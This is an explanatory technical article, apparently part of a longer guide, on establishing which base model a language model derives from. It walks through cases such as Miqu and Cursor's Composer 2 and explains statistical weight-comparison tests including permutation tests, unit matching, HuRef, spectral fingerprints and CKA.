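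*Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) gives an idea of how often a model card's text is enough to identify the base model. The benchmark has 2,055 test cases that involve identifying a derived model's base, and 94% of them are fine-tunes. Its cards omit the header, which can hold the base-model field. A simple program listed every model identifier in each card's remaining text. The correct base was on the list in 54.3% of cases, and when it was, it almost always came first. A human reader would do somewhat better, since people also recognise informal names such as "Llama 2 7B", but the cards alone would probably still leave many bases unidentified.

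Developers also often leave out how they made a model. Ajibode and colleagues studied 317,133 language models and found that more than half of the entries for the method of reuse, such as fine-tuning or merging, were blank. A developer may therefore name a model's parent without saying whether the model is a light fine-tune or the product of long further training.

A missing declaration should be recorded as "unknown". Treating it as "independent" would make a model appear more novel the less its developer publishes about it.

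### Names and architectures that mislead

Names can't reliably fill in the many blank fields, because models that share a name can have unrelated weights, as Vicuna v1.1 and v1.5 do, and Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. If Llama 2 was a development model, only v1.5 of the two Vicuna versions is related to it.

Models of different sizes within one release cause a similar confusion. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) puts pairs such as Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B in a separate category, "same-series". Such models share a design and a training pipeline but do not derive from one pretrained model. That is a sensible default for different sizes, but Llama-3.2-3B is an exception because Meta pruned it from Llama-3.1-8B.

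Names can also hide a shared base. DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B by fine-tuning Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on answers from its own R1 model. It made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B the same way from one of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. The two have DeepSeek's name and the same teacher, but they don't share weights with each other or with R1. If a method was developed on Llama-3.1-8B, only the Qwen version would test it on new weights.

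Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron models likewise start from Meta's weights. For instance, Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B is a cut-down and retrained version of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. But not every Nemotron model descends from Llama. Nvidia itself pretrained Nemotron 3 Super, which VentureBeat describes as a 120-billion-parameter hybrid of two architectures.

An identical architecture doesn't prove that two models' weights are related. Amber and OpenLLaMA have the same architecture as Llama 7B, but their developers trained both from scratch. Zhu and colleagues assembled 21 public models with this architecture, which came from six separate initialisations. Of the 210 possible pairs, 141 (67%) had independent weights. They chose the models for a test, so this isn't an estimate for the whole repository, but it shows that a rule based on architecture could fail badly.

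Models with different architectures can still share a base model. Upstage built SOLAR-10.7B by putting Mistral 7B's weights into the Llama 2 architecture and then duplicating layers to increase their number from 32 to 48. Someone comparing configuration files would see Llama's architecture and a layer count that matches neither model, and would have no reason to suspect Mistral.

### Two bases that came to light late

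Careful reading sometimes fails to identify a model's base because the developer has not yet disclosed it. On about 28 January 2024, a user called Miqu Dev uploaded a model named miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face. Its page gave the same prompt format as Mistral's models, and people guessed that the name stood for "Mistral quantised". As VentureBeat reported within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a quantised copy of an old Mistral model. Mensch added that the company had retrained that model from Llama 2.

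People had used public clues to trace Miqu to the right developer, Mistral, but the clues revealed little about its base model. Mistral had finished training Miqu on the day it released Mistral 7B, in September 2023, and the public learned of the connection to Llama 2 about four months later. Anyone who grouped models by developer would have put Miqu with Mistral 7B and treated it as a held-out model for a method developed on Llama 2 70B. Weight comparisons later linked Miqu to Llama 2 70B specifically, and they have also been used in other disputes over a model's origin.

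In the second case, Cursor, the company behind an AI coding tool, launched Composer 2 as its own model in March 2026. Within hours, a developer known as Fynn had routed the tool's traffic through a local server and found a model identifier that included `kimi-k2p5-rl`. Kimi K2.5 is an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. VentureBeat reports that Cursor had blocked this kind of inspection for its previous model, Composer 1.5, and quickly blocked it again.

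The identifier alone would only have suggested a connection, but Cursor confirmed it within hours, and Moonshot said that Cursor had obtained the model through an authorised commercial partnership. Cursor co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission a mistake, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*. The licence's attribution requirement did not guarantee disclosure either, as VentureBeat suggests that Cursor may not have met it at first.

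Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names Kimi K2.5 as the base model. The company chose it after comparing candidates on coding knowledge and other measures, continued its pretraining on mostly code, and then applied reinforcement learning. Cursor says the base accounts for about a quarter of the total computing. The later training could have changed the model's behaviour a lot, but Composer 2 is still a derivative of Kimi K2.5. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* explains that Cursor used the same base for its next model, Composer 2.5, so a held-out set that includes both contains two models with a shared base.

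Cursor's launch announcement for Composer 2 did not disclose that the model was based on Kimi K2.5, so a researcher relying on it would have counted the two as unrelated. It makes sense to record the date of each check and repeat the check before publishing results.

### A lineage table for six models

The table below applies the procedure to six models. It gives exact sizes because Llemma-7B and Miqu-70B trace back to different Llama 2 models, which Meta trained separately. The last column marks the entries that can't be fully settled from documents.

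| Model | Immediate parent | Earliest known ancestor | Best evidence | Test still needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek's documentation | Weight test, to see whether Llama 3.1 8B shares weights with Llama 3 8B |
| Llemma-7B | CodeLlama-7B | Llama 2 7B | Public documentation, and the weight test by Zhu and colleagues | None |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | None | None; trained from scratch | Public documentation, and the same weight test | None |
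| Monarch-7B | Three fine-tunes, merged | Mistral 7B | The author's published recipe, as Bin Adil and Aamir report it | Weight test, to confirm the base of each parent |
| Miqu-70B | Llama 2 70B | Llama 2 70B | Mensch's statement for Llama 2, and a weight test for the size | None |
| Composer 2 | Kimi K2.5 | Kimi K2, from which Moonshot made K2.5 | Cursor's technical report and Moonshot's confirmation | Output test, for anyone who wants independent confirmation, since outsiders don't have the weights |

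## Testing two sets of weights for independence

Published documents leave some relationships between models unclear, such as whether Llama 3.1 8B shares weights with Llama 3 8B. When both models' weights are public, anyone can compare them directly. But it is hard to tell how much similarity indicates a relationship, because unrelated models of the same design can have quite similar weights. Zhu and colleagues devised a test that uses only the two models being compared to estimate how similar they would be if they were unrelated.

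### Why a similarity score is not enough

According to KoreaTechDesk, Ko Suk-hyun, chief executive of Sionic AI, publicly suggested that the Korean company Upstage might have made its model Solar Open 100B by fine-tuning GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. The accusation rested on a single score, a cosine similarity of 96.8% between the two models' LayerNorm weights. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, with 100% meaning exactly the same direction and 0% meaning no relation.

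LayerNorm weights are multipliers that rescale activations inside the network. They normally start at 1 and tend to stay positive, so two lists of them point in roughly the same direction even if the models are unrelated. For example, the lists (0.9, 1.1, 1.3) and (1.2, 1.0, 0.8) have a cosine similarity of 0.95, even though one rises where the other falls. *solar vs glm*, an analysis of the same two models, concludes that LayerNorm weights alone aren't enough to determine whether one model derives from another.

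Choosing better weights to compare reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. For a statistic based on attention weights, Bin Adil and Aamir cite correlations of roughly 0.3 to 0.7 for unrelated pairs of models and above 0.9 for derived pairs, so a score of 0.8 would be hard to interpret.

Ideally, an investigator would retrain the first model many times from new random weights and measure how similar each new version is to the second model. If the original were far more similar to the second model than any retrained version was, the two models would almost certainly be related. Retraining a large language model many times is too expensive, but an investigator can make equivalent copies with very little computation.

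### Reordered copies as stand-ins for unrelated models

Each layer of a Llama model contains a small network called an MLP, which passes its input through a set of hidden units. For an input $x$, its output is

$$f(x) = D\,\big(\sigma(Gx) \odot Ux\big)$$

where $U$, $G$ and $D$ are matrices of weights (the up, gate and down projections), $\sigma$ is a fixed function applied to each number, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Row 5 of $U$, row 5 of $G$ and column 5 of $D$ all belong to hidden unit 5. If someone moves unit 5 to position 90 in all three matrices, the output stays the same, because the down projection simply adds up the same contributions in a different order.

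The order of the units comes from the random initialisation, and before training every order is equally likely. Common training methods such as stochastic gradient descent and Adam update every unit by the same rule, so starting with the units in a different order would have produced the same final model with its units in that order. A reordered copy of a finished model is therefore exactly as likely an outcome of training as the model itself. Zhu and colleagues use such copies in place of retrained models.

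A second model that started from its own random weights should resemble the first model about equally whether the first model's order is kept or shuffled. A derivative of the first model inherits that order, so it should resemble the actual model much more than the shuffled copies.

### The permutation test

The test starts with any measure of how far apart two sets of weights are. The investigator calculates the distance $d_0$ between the two real models, then shuffles the first model's units at random $T$ times and calculates the distance $d_t$ from each shuffled copy to the second model. The p-value is

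$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{t : d_t < d_0\}}{T+1}$$

where the symbol # means "the number of". The 1 in the numerator counts the real order as one of the $T+1$ orders under comparison, and Zhu and colleagues break ties at random.

When the models are unrelated, the real distance is equally likely to rank anywhere among the $T+1$ distances, so every p-value from $1/(T+1)$ to 1 is equally likely. This makes the p-values exact, so a threshold of 0.01 produces false alarms for 1% of unrelated pairs, whatever data the developers used.

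With $T$ shuffles, the p-value cannot be lower than $1/(T+1)$. Zhu and colleagues used 99 shuffles, which gives a minimum of 0.01. They shuffled both the hidden units and the positions in the vectors that pass between layers. A p-value of one in a million would take 999,999 shuffles, each with a new comparison of billions of weights.

### Why raw distances misled earlier work

*Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024), a paper on planting identifying signals in models, argued that the distance between two models' weights is an unreliable sign of descent. Zhu and colleagues report that it found related models are sometimes further apart than unrelated ones. They used the same kind of distance in their permutation test and easily separated related from unrelated pairs. They suggest that the test's shuffling puts the distances on a common scale.

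A formula for a single weight matrix supports that explanation. If $A$ and $B$ are the matrices of the two models and $\pi A$ is a shuffled version of $A$, then

$$\lVert \pi A - B\rVert^2 = \lVert A\rVert^2 + \lVert B\rVert^2 - 2\,\langle \pi A, B\rangle.$$

The first two terms depend only on the size of the weights, so they can make one pair of models look far apart and another look close for reasons unrelated to descent. Shuffling the weights changes only the last term, which measures how well the two sets line up.

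Raw distance between weights can make two unrelated models look more closely related than a base model and its fine-tune. In an invented example, each model has three hidden units and one weight per unit. The base model has weights (3, −2, 1) and its fine-tune has (3.6, −2.8, 1.0), so they are 1.0 apart. The two unrelated models have much smaller weights, (0.3, −0.2, 0.1) and (−0.1, 0.2, 0.3), and are only 0.6 apart.

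Three units have six possible orders. For the base and its fine-tune, the actual order gives the smallest distance, and the next smallest is about 3.4. For the unrelated models, four of the other five orders give a smaller distance than the actual one. Six orders are too few for a convincing p-value, but real layers have thousands of units and therefore vastly more possible orders.

### Matching units instead of shuffling them

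To avoid the minimum p-value, Zhu and colleagues replaced the distance with a measure whose distribution for unrelated models is already known, so it requires no shuffling.

The first step is to match the hidden units of the two models in one layer. In the Llama 7B design, each of the 32 layers has 11,008 hidden units, and each unit has a row of 4,096 weights in the up projection. The program calculates the cosine similarity of every row in one model with every row in the other, about 121 million comparisons per layer. It then pairs each unit with exactly one partner in the other model, choosing the pairing with the highest total similarity.

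Most units in a base model should pair with the same-numbered unit in its fine-tune. If the two models are unrelated, the program still finds the best pairing, but every possible pairing is equally likely to be the best.

The next step measures how close the pairing is to the original order, using Spearman's rank correlation. If $d_i$ is the number of places between unit $i$ and its partner, and $h$ is the number of units, then

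$$r = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{h(h^2-1)}, \qquad t = r\sqrt{\frac{h-2}{1-r^2}}.$$

A correlation of 1 means that every unit matched its own counterpart, and unrelated models should score near 0. Student's t-distribution with $h-2$ degrees of freedom converts $t$ to a p-value.

Suppose a layer has eight units, and all of them match their counterparts except that units 4 and 5 have swapped places. Two units are off by one place each, so $\sum d_i^2 = 2$ and

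$$r = 1 - \frac{6 \times 2}{8 \times 63} \approx 0.976, \qquad t \approx 0.976\sqrt{\frac{6}{1-0.953}} \approx 11.0.$$

The resulting p-value is about 0.00002. If units 1 to 8 instead matched units 5, 2, 8, 1, 7, 3, 6 and 4 respectively, the correlation would be about 0.05 and the p-value about 0.46, which is typical of unrelated models.

With only eight units, the t distribution is a rough approximation. Of the 40,320 ways to pair the units, eight are at least as close to the original order as this one: the perfect match and the seven swaps of neighbours. The exact p-value is therefore 8/40,320, or about 0.0002, which is ten times the approximate figure. The approximation is much better for layers with thousands of units, but the exact size of a p-value such as $10^{-300}$ is still unreliable.

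This result also requires the swapped units to be neighbours. If units 1 and 8 swapped instead, the correlation would fall to −0.17, because the formula squares the distances. In a layer of 11,008 units, swapping the first and last would lower the correlation only to about 0.999, so a few bad matches do little harm. A layer this large also makes weak correlations detectable, since a correlation of just 0.05 would give a p-value below one in ten million.

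### Combining the layers

Each layer gives its own p-value, and Fisher's method combines them. For $L$ layers with p-values $p_1$ to $p_L$, it calculates

$$X = -2\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ln p_\ell$$

and compares $X$ with a chi-squared distribution with $2L$ degrees of freedom. The sum grows when many layers have low p-values, even if none is striking alone. If all 32 layers of a Llama 7B model had a p-value of 0.2, the combined value would be about 0.0015.

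Fisher's method is valid only if the p-values are independent when the models are unrelated. P-values from different layers are independent because one can reorder the units in each layer without affecting any other layer. The up and gate projections of the same layer don't meet this condition because their rows have the same order, so using both would count the same evidence twice.

Zhu and colleagues ran the matching in two ways. One matches rows of the up-projection weights. The other feeds the same text to both models and matches the activity of their hidden units. They used tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary as the text, because the test is valid for any input.

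Ahmed's *LLM Model Tracing* provides the code for the test. The user names two models on Hugging Face and chooses `csu` for the version based on weights or `csh` for the one based on activations. Another script tests every pair in a list, so it can check a whole held-out set against the development models. Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B have the same architecture, so a single run of `csu` could show whether their weights are independent, which the documents leave open.

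### What the test assumes

The two models must have the same architecture, or at least the same number of hidden units in the layers compared. The test also assumes that random initialization and training treat all hidden units alike. A developer could violate this assumption by giving each unit a learning rate that depends on its position, but Zhu and colleagues call this example contrived. The proof must be slightly generalized to cover dropout, which switches off random units during training, but developers of language models rarely use dropout now.

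The test's assumptions about training have to hold for only one of the two models. A developer who knows how their own model was trained can therefore trust a low p-value from comparing it with another developer's model, without having to trust that developer's account of how the other model was trained.

A high p-value is easier to fake than a low one, because someone can fine-tune a model and then shuffle its hidden units so that its weights no longer line up with the base model's, without changing its behavior. When Zhu and colleagues rearranged the weights of Llama 2 7B without changing its outputs, the weight-matching test gave p = 0.517 against the original, as if the two were unrelated. They also have a version of the test that is more robust to rearranged weights and altered architectures, but it doesn't guarantee exact p-values.

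This is a minor concern for most held-out sets, because a developer who shares a fine-tune openly has no reason to scramble its weights. But if a company has a motive to hide a model's base, a high p-value from the simple test is weak evidence that the two models are independent.

A low p-value also doesn't show whether one model is the other's parent or its sibling. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) addresses the narrower question of whether one model descends directly from another. On the Llama 3 family, its method gives a true parent–child pair a higher score than a false one about 98% of the time. Someone assembling a held-out set usually doesn't need this information, because a sibling of a development model is as much a problem as its child.

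### Results on 21 models

Zhu and colleagues ran the tests on the 21 public models with the Llama 7B architecture, whose origins were already documented. Of the 210 pairs, 69 share a base model and 141 don't. Both matching tests gave extremely low p-values for all 69 related pairs, and p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1 for the unrelated pairs. The table shows the results for eight models compared with Llama 2 7B.

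| Model compared with Llama 2 7B | Shares weights? | Distance, 99 shuffles | Matched weights | Matched activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B (the first version) | No | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Vicuna 7B v1.1 | No | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| Amber | No | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.88 |
| OpenLLaMA 7B | No | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| Vicuna 7B v1.5 | Yes | 0.01 | below $10^{-307}$ | below $10^{-307}$ |
| CodeLlama 7B | Yes | 0.01 | below $10^{-307}$ | below $10^{-307}$ |
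| Llemma 7B | Yes | 0.01 | below $10^{-307}$ | below $10^{-307}$ |
| Orca 2 7B | Yes | 0.01 | below $10^{-307}$ | below $10^{-307}$ |

The values below $10^{-307}$ are too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to represent properly. The lowest possible value with 99 shuffles is 0.01, so in the four cases with that value, no shuffled copy came closer to the other model than the original did.

Llemma is the hardest case in the table, because its developers trained it on 750 billion further tokens. Its hidden units still kept enough of their order to give a p-value as extreme as Vicuna's, which suggests that the test could work even after much more training. These results don't show how much more, since Zhu and colleagues give no example of a related pair that the test missed.

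Of the 69 successes, 66 are pairs within the Llama 2 group, which includes twelve of the 21 models. Nearly all the evidence that the test detects related models of this architecture therefore comes from a single base. The low false-alarm rate is better supported, because it follows from the proof and doesn't depend on which models the researchers chose.

The related pairs also all share a fully pretrained base. Two models can be related under Zhu and colleagues' definition even if they share only their random initialisation, like the Pythia models that Tang and colleagues found to be less distinct than their release suggested. The test should detect such pairs if enough of the original order survives training, but this experiment doesn't measure how often it would detect them.

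Zhu and colleagues also compared Llama 2 70B with three other models of its size and architecture, using matched weights. Miqu-70B, the leaked Mistral model, gave a p-value below $10^{-307}$. The leaked file was quantised, so rounding the weights evidently didn't hide the relationship. The p-values were 0.571 for Llama-3.1-70B and 0.539 for Palmyra-Fin-70B-32K, a finance model.

A p-value of 0.571 means that about 57% of unrelated pairs would match at least as well as Llama 2 70B and Llama 3.1 70B do. This is strong evidence of independence because known derivatives get extremely small p-values, so a derivative that Meta made in the ordinary way would be very unlikely to score 0.571. Someone who developed a method on Llama 2 70B can reasonably count Llama 3.1 70B as independent in weights, but should count Miqu-70B as a derivative.

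### Two models trained alike from different starts

Two models with the same design and the same training data might end up so similar that a test wrongly classifies them as related. To check, Zhu and colleagues ran the tests on the two OLMo 7B models described earlier, at four points during training.

| Training tokens | Distance, 99 shuffles | Matched weights | Matched activations |
|---|---|---|---|
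| 100 million | 0.07 | 0.641 | 0.119 |
| 1 billion | 0.06 | 0.789 | 0.483 |
| 10 billion | 0.93 | 0.707 | 0.277 |
| 18 billion | 0.64 | 0.819 | 0.141 |

None of the 12 p-values is below 0.05, and they don't fall steadily as training continues. This is the correct result, because the models share no weights. The experiment is small, with one pair of models trained on less than 1% as many tokens as Llama 2, which used roughly two trillion. However, the proof already covers models with identical training data, so the experiment mainly checks that the proof's assumptions hold in practice.

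The two models may still behave very much alike, even though they share no weights. After 18 billion tokens of training, their next-token probabilities differed slightly less than those of Llama 2 7B and its fine-tune Vicuna v1.5. Both OLMo models were early in training, so the comparison with finished models is only suggestive.

*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) supports the same conclusion. It measures how closely models' predictions follow simple patterns, such as the frequency of short word sequences, and includes models trained from several random starts. It reports that models go through consistent phases of behaviour even when their architecture, training data and size differ.

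Distillation can also make one model behave like another without copying its weights. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026), which compares seven ways of detecting lineage, counts distilled students as unrelated to their teachers, as Zhu and colleagues do. A student trained from its own random initial weights would therefore pass the test even if it had learned a development model's weaknesses.

The test is therefore most useful for methods that depend on a model's particular weights, such as probes. If a probe built on one of the OLMo models worked on the other, that would be good evidence that it doesn't rely on features being in the same place, but poor evidence that it works on models with different training data. Someone who wants held-out models that behave independently should also look for different data, a different developer and different safety training, which this test can't check.

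### False alarms when there are many pairs

A threshold of 0.01 applies to each pair separately, so the expected number of false alarms among 141 unrelated pairs is 141 × 0.01, or about 1.4. If the pairs were independent of one another, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 76%. They aren't independent, because each model appears in many pairs, so the actual chance may differ, but the expected number is the same.

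The problem is worst for the permutation test with 99 shuffles, where the lowest possible p-value is 0.01. Every related pair in the experiment got that value, but an unrelated pair also has a 1% chance of getting it, so the p-value alone can't distinguish such a pair from a related one.

The usual remedy is a stricter threshold. The simplest version divides the threshold by the number of pairs, so keeping the chance of any false alarm below 1% across 210 pairs requires a threshold of about 0.00005 for each pair. Holm's method is slightly more lenient. It compares the lowest p-value with the original threshold divided by the number of pairs, the next lowest with the original threshold divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that is too high. *PerfArena* (2026), a benchmark of the speed of code written by language models, applies Holm's method to all 78 pairs of the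 models it ranks.

A stricter threshold needs more shuffles. With 99 shuffles, the lowest possible p-value is about 200 times the corrected threshold for 210 pairs, so no pair could pass. *UtilityBench* (2026) uses the same formula with 9,999 shuffles for a different kind of comparison, which gives a minimum of 0.0001. That is still about twice the threshold for 210 pairs, which would take 20,999 shuffles to reach.

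The matching tests avoid this difficulty. A p-value threshold of one in a million would still have caught all 69 related pairs, with an expected 0.00014 false alarms among the 141 unrelated pairs. In a typical check of ten held-out models against five development models, a threshold of 0.01 would produce up to 0.5 false alarms on average, while one in a million would produce practically none. A p-value between the two, such as 0.001, would be unusual for either an unrelated model or an ordinary fine-tune, so the individual layers would be worth checking in case the models share only some of them.

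## Testing weights that were merged, resized or rearranged

The exact test compares units by position, so it needs two models with the same number of hidden units in the same order. Pruning removes some of those units, adding layers shifts the layers that follow, and a developer can reorder the units to hide a model's origin. A merged model usually keeps its parents' order, so the exact test can detect the merge, but the result doesn't show how much each parent contributed. Researchers have built other tests for these cases that handle more kinds of change, but none keeps the exact test's guaranteed false-alarm rate.

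### Matching each layer twice

Shuffling a layer's hidden units preserves the model's output only if each unit's rows in the gate and up projections move to the same new position. Zhu and colleagues' robust test relies on this.

The investigator feeds the same text to both models and records the gate and up activity of every unit. A program then matches the models' units twice, once by gate activity and once by up activity. Finally, it computes a Spearman correlation as in the exact test, but between the two matchings instead of between one matching and the original order.

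Suppose a layer has four units, and a copy stores them at positions 3, 1, 4 and 2. The exact test compares the matching (3, 1, 4, 2) with the order (1, 2, 3, 4) and gets a correlation of 0, as if the models were unrelated. The robust test compares the gate matching with the up matching. Both are (3, 1, 4, 2), so the correlation is 1. If the two models have different numbers of units, the program pads the smaller one with zeros.

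On the 21 models with the Llama 7B architecture, this test also gave values below $10^{-307}$ for all 69 related pairs, and values spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1 for the 141 unrelated pairs. The output therefore behaves like a p-value, but nobody has proved that it is one. The exact test is valid because the order of the units is random. The robust test also requires that unrelated models don't have units that resemble each other in both gate and up activity. Two models that learned the same feature from the same data might have such units.

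Zhu and colleagues replaced the MLPs of Vicuna 7B v1.5 one at a time with a new one, twice as wide, which they trained from random weights to imitate the original. Every replaced layer still matched the corresponding layer of Llama 2 7B, with values below $10^{-26}$. As they point out, this makes the test robust against a developer who retrains layers to hide their origin. But since the new layers didn't start from the original weights, the test evidently detects a copied function as well as copied weights.

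The robust test gave values of 0.809, 0.443, 0.343 and 0.027 for the two OLMo models with separate random starts at the four points in training. Four unrelated values would include one that low about 10% of the time, so this may be chance, but the values fall as training continues. A threshold far below 0.01 is sensible here, and real derivatives have values well below it.

For models without gated layers, such as GPT-2, the researchers first trained a gated stand-in to imitate a layer of each model, then compared the stand-ins. The p-value against the original GPT-2 was $3 \times 10^{-61}$ for a fine-tune of it and 0.36 for the earlier, unrelated GPT.

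### How Llama 3.2 was cut from Llama 3.1

The robust test can also compare any layer of one model with any layer of another. Zhu and colleagues used this to work out which parts of Llama-3.1-8B became Llama-3.2-3B. Meta had already said that it pruned the larger model, but not which layers it kept.

They compared all 32 layers of the 8B model with all 28 layers of the 3B model (896 pairs) and counted a value below 0.0001 as a match. At that threshold, about 0.09 false matches would be expected if the values were true p-values. Each layer of the 3B model matched exactly one layer of the 8B model, in the same order. The four unmatched layers were 11, 17, 23 and 29, so Meta seems to have removed every sixth layer, starting with layer 11.

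The matching also shows that the 8,192 units left in the first layer come from all over the original 14,336, not just from the first 8,192.

The test did less well on Llama-3.2-1B, which Meta pruned from the same model. It matched 13 of the 16 layers, which was still enough to make the overall relationship obvious. It found no match for layers 12 to 14, although the spacing of their neighbours suggests that they came from layers 24, 27 and 30 of the original model. A single unmatched layer is therefore weak evidence that the layer is new.

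Spliced models need to be compared matrix by matrix, because a developer may copy only some of the matrices in a layer. Zhu and colleagues applied the matching from the exact test to individual matrices in the first layer of StripedHyena-Nous-7B and Mistral-7B. The attention query matrices gave $6 \times 10^{-190}$, but the up projections gave 0.716. Checking only the up projections would have revealed no sign of Mistral in that layer.

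### Products of weights that cancel a rearrangement

*HuRef* (2024) takes a different approach to rearranged weights. It multiplies certain matrices together so that the rearrangement cancels out. One of its three products is

$$M = E\,W_Q^{\top}W_K\,E^{\top}$$

where $E$ is the embedding matrix, which has one row for each token, and $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the query and key matrices of an attention layer. Suppose someone rotates the model's internal space with a matrix $R$, which turns $E$ into $ER$, $W_Q$ into $W_QR$ and $W_K$ into $W_KR$. Each $R$ in the product then meets its own transpose, and since $RR^{\top}$ is the identity matrix, $M$ stays the same. Shuffling the positions is one kind of rotation, so it cancels too. The investigator calculates the products for both models and takes the cosine similarity.

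The formula leaves out the LayerNorm multipliers between the embedding and the attention matrices. Zhu and colleagues exploited this by rotating Llama 2 7B and changing its multipliers, then adjusting the other weights so that the outputs stayed identical. The three HuRef scores between the original and the altered copy were 0.08, 0.09 and 0.10, while unrelated models scored up to 0.13. The robust test still gave a value below $10^{-307}$ for this pair.

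Few people who share a fine-tune would go to that trouble, so heavy training is a more common problem. In *ATTNDIFF*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured HuRef scores of only 0.51 for both CodeLlama and Llemma against Llama 2 7B. In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen and colleagues got 0.38 for two unrelated models, Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek-LLM-7B, although the next highest of their 27 unrelated pairs scored 0.09. The exact test doesn't have this problem with CodeLlama or Llemma, so HuRef adds little when two models have the same architecture. HuRef also compares models layer by layer, and Chen and colleagues could not apply it to models with different numbers of layers.

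### Singular values

Every weight matrix amounts to a rotation, a stretch along several directions, and another rotation. The stretch factors are the matrix's singular values. Rotating a matrix or shuffling its rows or columns doesn't change them. If two models have matrices of different sizes, we can still compare the general shape of their lists of singular values.

Chen and colleagues reduce each matrix to the square root of the sum of its squared singular values. This equals the square root of the sum of its squared weights, so it measures the overall size of the matrix and takes little compute. They do this for seven types of matrix in every layer, which gives each model seven curves from the first layer to the last. If one model has fewer layers, they stretch its curves to match the other's length. The score, called Trace, is the average correlation between the two models' curves.

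Models with a common base scored at least 0.997. Models of different sizes from one series scored between 0.45 and 0.93, and models from different developers between 0.03 and 0.62. There are two reasons to doubt that these scores separate models with a common base from the others as cleanly as they appear to.

One pair is Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B, which the paper classifies as separately trained members of a series. This pair scored 0.67 on AWM, another weight comparison in the same paper, while no other pair in that group scored above 0.09. The two models may well share weights. If they do, Trace ranks them wrongly, because it gave them 0.87, below the 0.93 for two Pythia models of different sizes.

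Noise is the other reason intermediate Trace scores are hard to rely on. Although the researchers describe the scores as stable when tiny random changes are added to the weights, this is true of the pairs with a shared base but not of some others. The score for Gemma 2B and Gemma 7B fell from 0.62 to 0.03, and the score for Mistral and Mixtral fell from 0.87 to 0.43.

The paper's second measure compares the directions of the stretch instead of its size. It takes the 256 strongest directions in each matrix and finds the ones that moved most between two models. The resulting score can show how much training separates a derivative from its base. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.976 against a version fine-tuned on 5,200 examples, and 0.889 against one fine-tuned on 52,000. But the score does not measure how differently two models behave. Storing Qwen2.5-7B at four-bit precision lowered the score to 0.36,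 far below the 0.82 of Alibaba's instruction-tuned version.

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models*, use only the gate projections. They keep the largest singular values of each one, scale them to add up to 1, and calculate

$$f = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \bar\sigma_i \ln \bar\sigma_i\Big)$$

which is roughly the number of directions that matter. Four equal singular values give 4, while shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give about 2.6. They then average $f$ within eight groups of layers, from the first to the last, so a model of any depth becomes a list of eight numbers. The similarity of two models is the squared correlation between their lists.

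With a threshold of 0.9, the method detected 27 of 30 related pairs and wrongly flagged 4 of 90 unrelated ones, a false-alarm rate of 4.4%. If the eight numbers in unrelated models varied independently, a squared correlation that high would occur only about 0.03% of the time. The observed rate is higher, evidently because separately trained models have similar trends from early to late layers. At a rate of 4.4%, checking ten held-out models against five development models would produce about two false alarms.

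The method still worked after some large changes. A Mistral 7B model that had lost 6 of its 32 layers scored 0.92 against the original. When He and colleagues tried to evade their own fingerprint, they lowered the score of a Qwen fine-tune to 0.89 while raising its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by only 3%.

### Comparing activations

Two models with different numbers of units can still respond to the same prompts, so an investigator can ask whether prompts that produce similar activity in one model also do so in the other. Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, measures this. If $X$ holds the first model's activations, with one row per prompt and one column per unit, and $Y$ holds the second model's, then after subtracting each column's average

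$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert X^{\top}Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}.$$

The symbol $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ means the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result is between 0 and 1.

For example, suppose one model has a single unit whose activity on three prompts is (−1, 0, 1). The other model has two units, one with the same activity and one with activity (1, −2, 1), which is uncorrelated with the first. The CKA is $4/(2 \times 6.32)$, or about 0.32. Without the second unit it would be 1. Shuffling or rotating the units of either model does not change the CKA.

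*REEF* (2025) uses CKA to compare models' internal representations. It rarely misses a fine-tune. Zhang and colleagues measured REEF scores above 0.99 for all six Llama 2 derivatives they tested, including Llemma. But unrelated models can also score highly, perhaps because the prompts have a structure that any competent language model picks up.

*FNF* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) reports a CKA of 0.91 between ChatGLM2-6B and Llama 3 8B, which come from different developers, but only 0.74 between the chat version of Llama 2 7B and its relative Vicuna v1.5. No CKA threshold could therefore classify both pairs correctly. In tests by He and colleagues on 29 pairs, REEF scored a randomly chosen related pair above a randomly chosen unrelated pair 89% of the time. An adapted version of HuRef separated the same pairs perfectly.

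Zhang and colleagues' method, AttnDiff, tries to remove the effect of the prompts by comparing each prompt with a near-copy in which one changed word reverses the meaning, such as "never" and "always" in a sentence about parallel lines. For each attention head, it subtracts one prompt's attention pattern from the other's and keeps the three largest singular values of the difference. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so every prompt pair produces 3,072 numbers. It then uses CKA to compare the two models across 60 prompt pairs.

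The paper gives scores above 0.98 for related models and below 0.22 for unrelated families. However, EvoLLM-JP-7B, a weighted merge of three models, scored between 0.956 and 0.9996 against its parents, so 0.98 is not a reliable minimum for related models.

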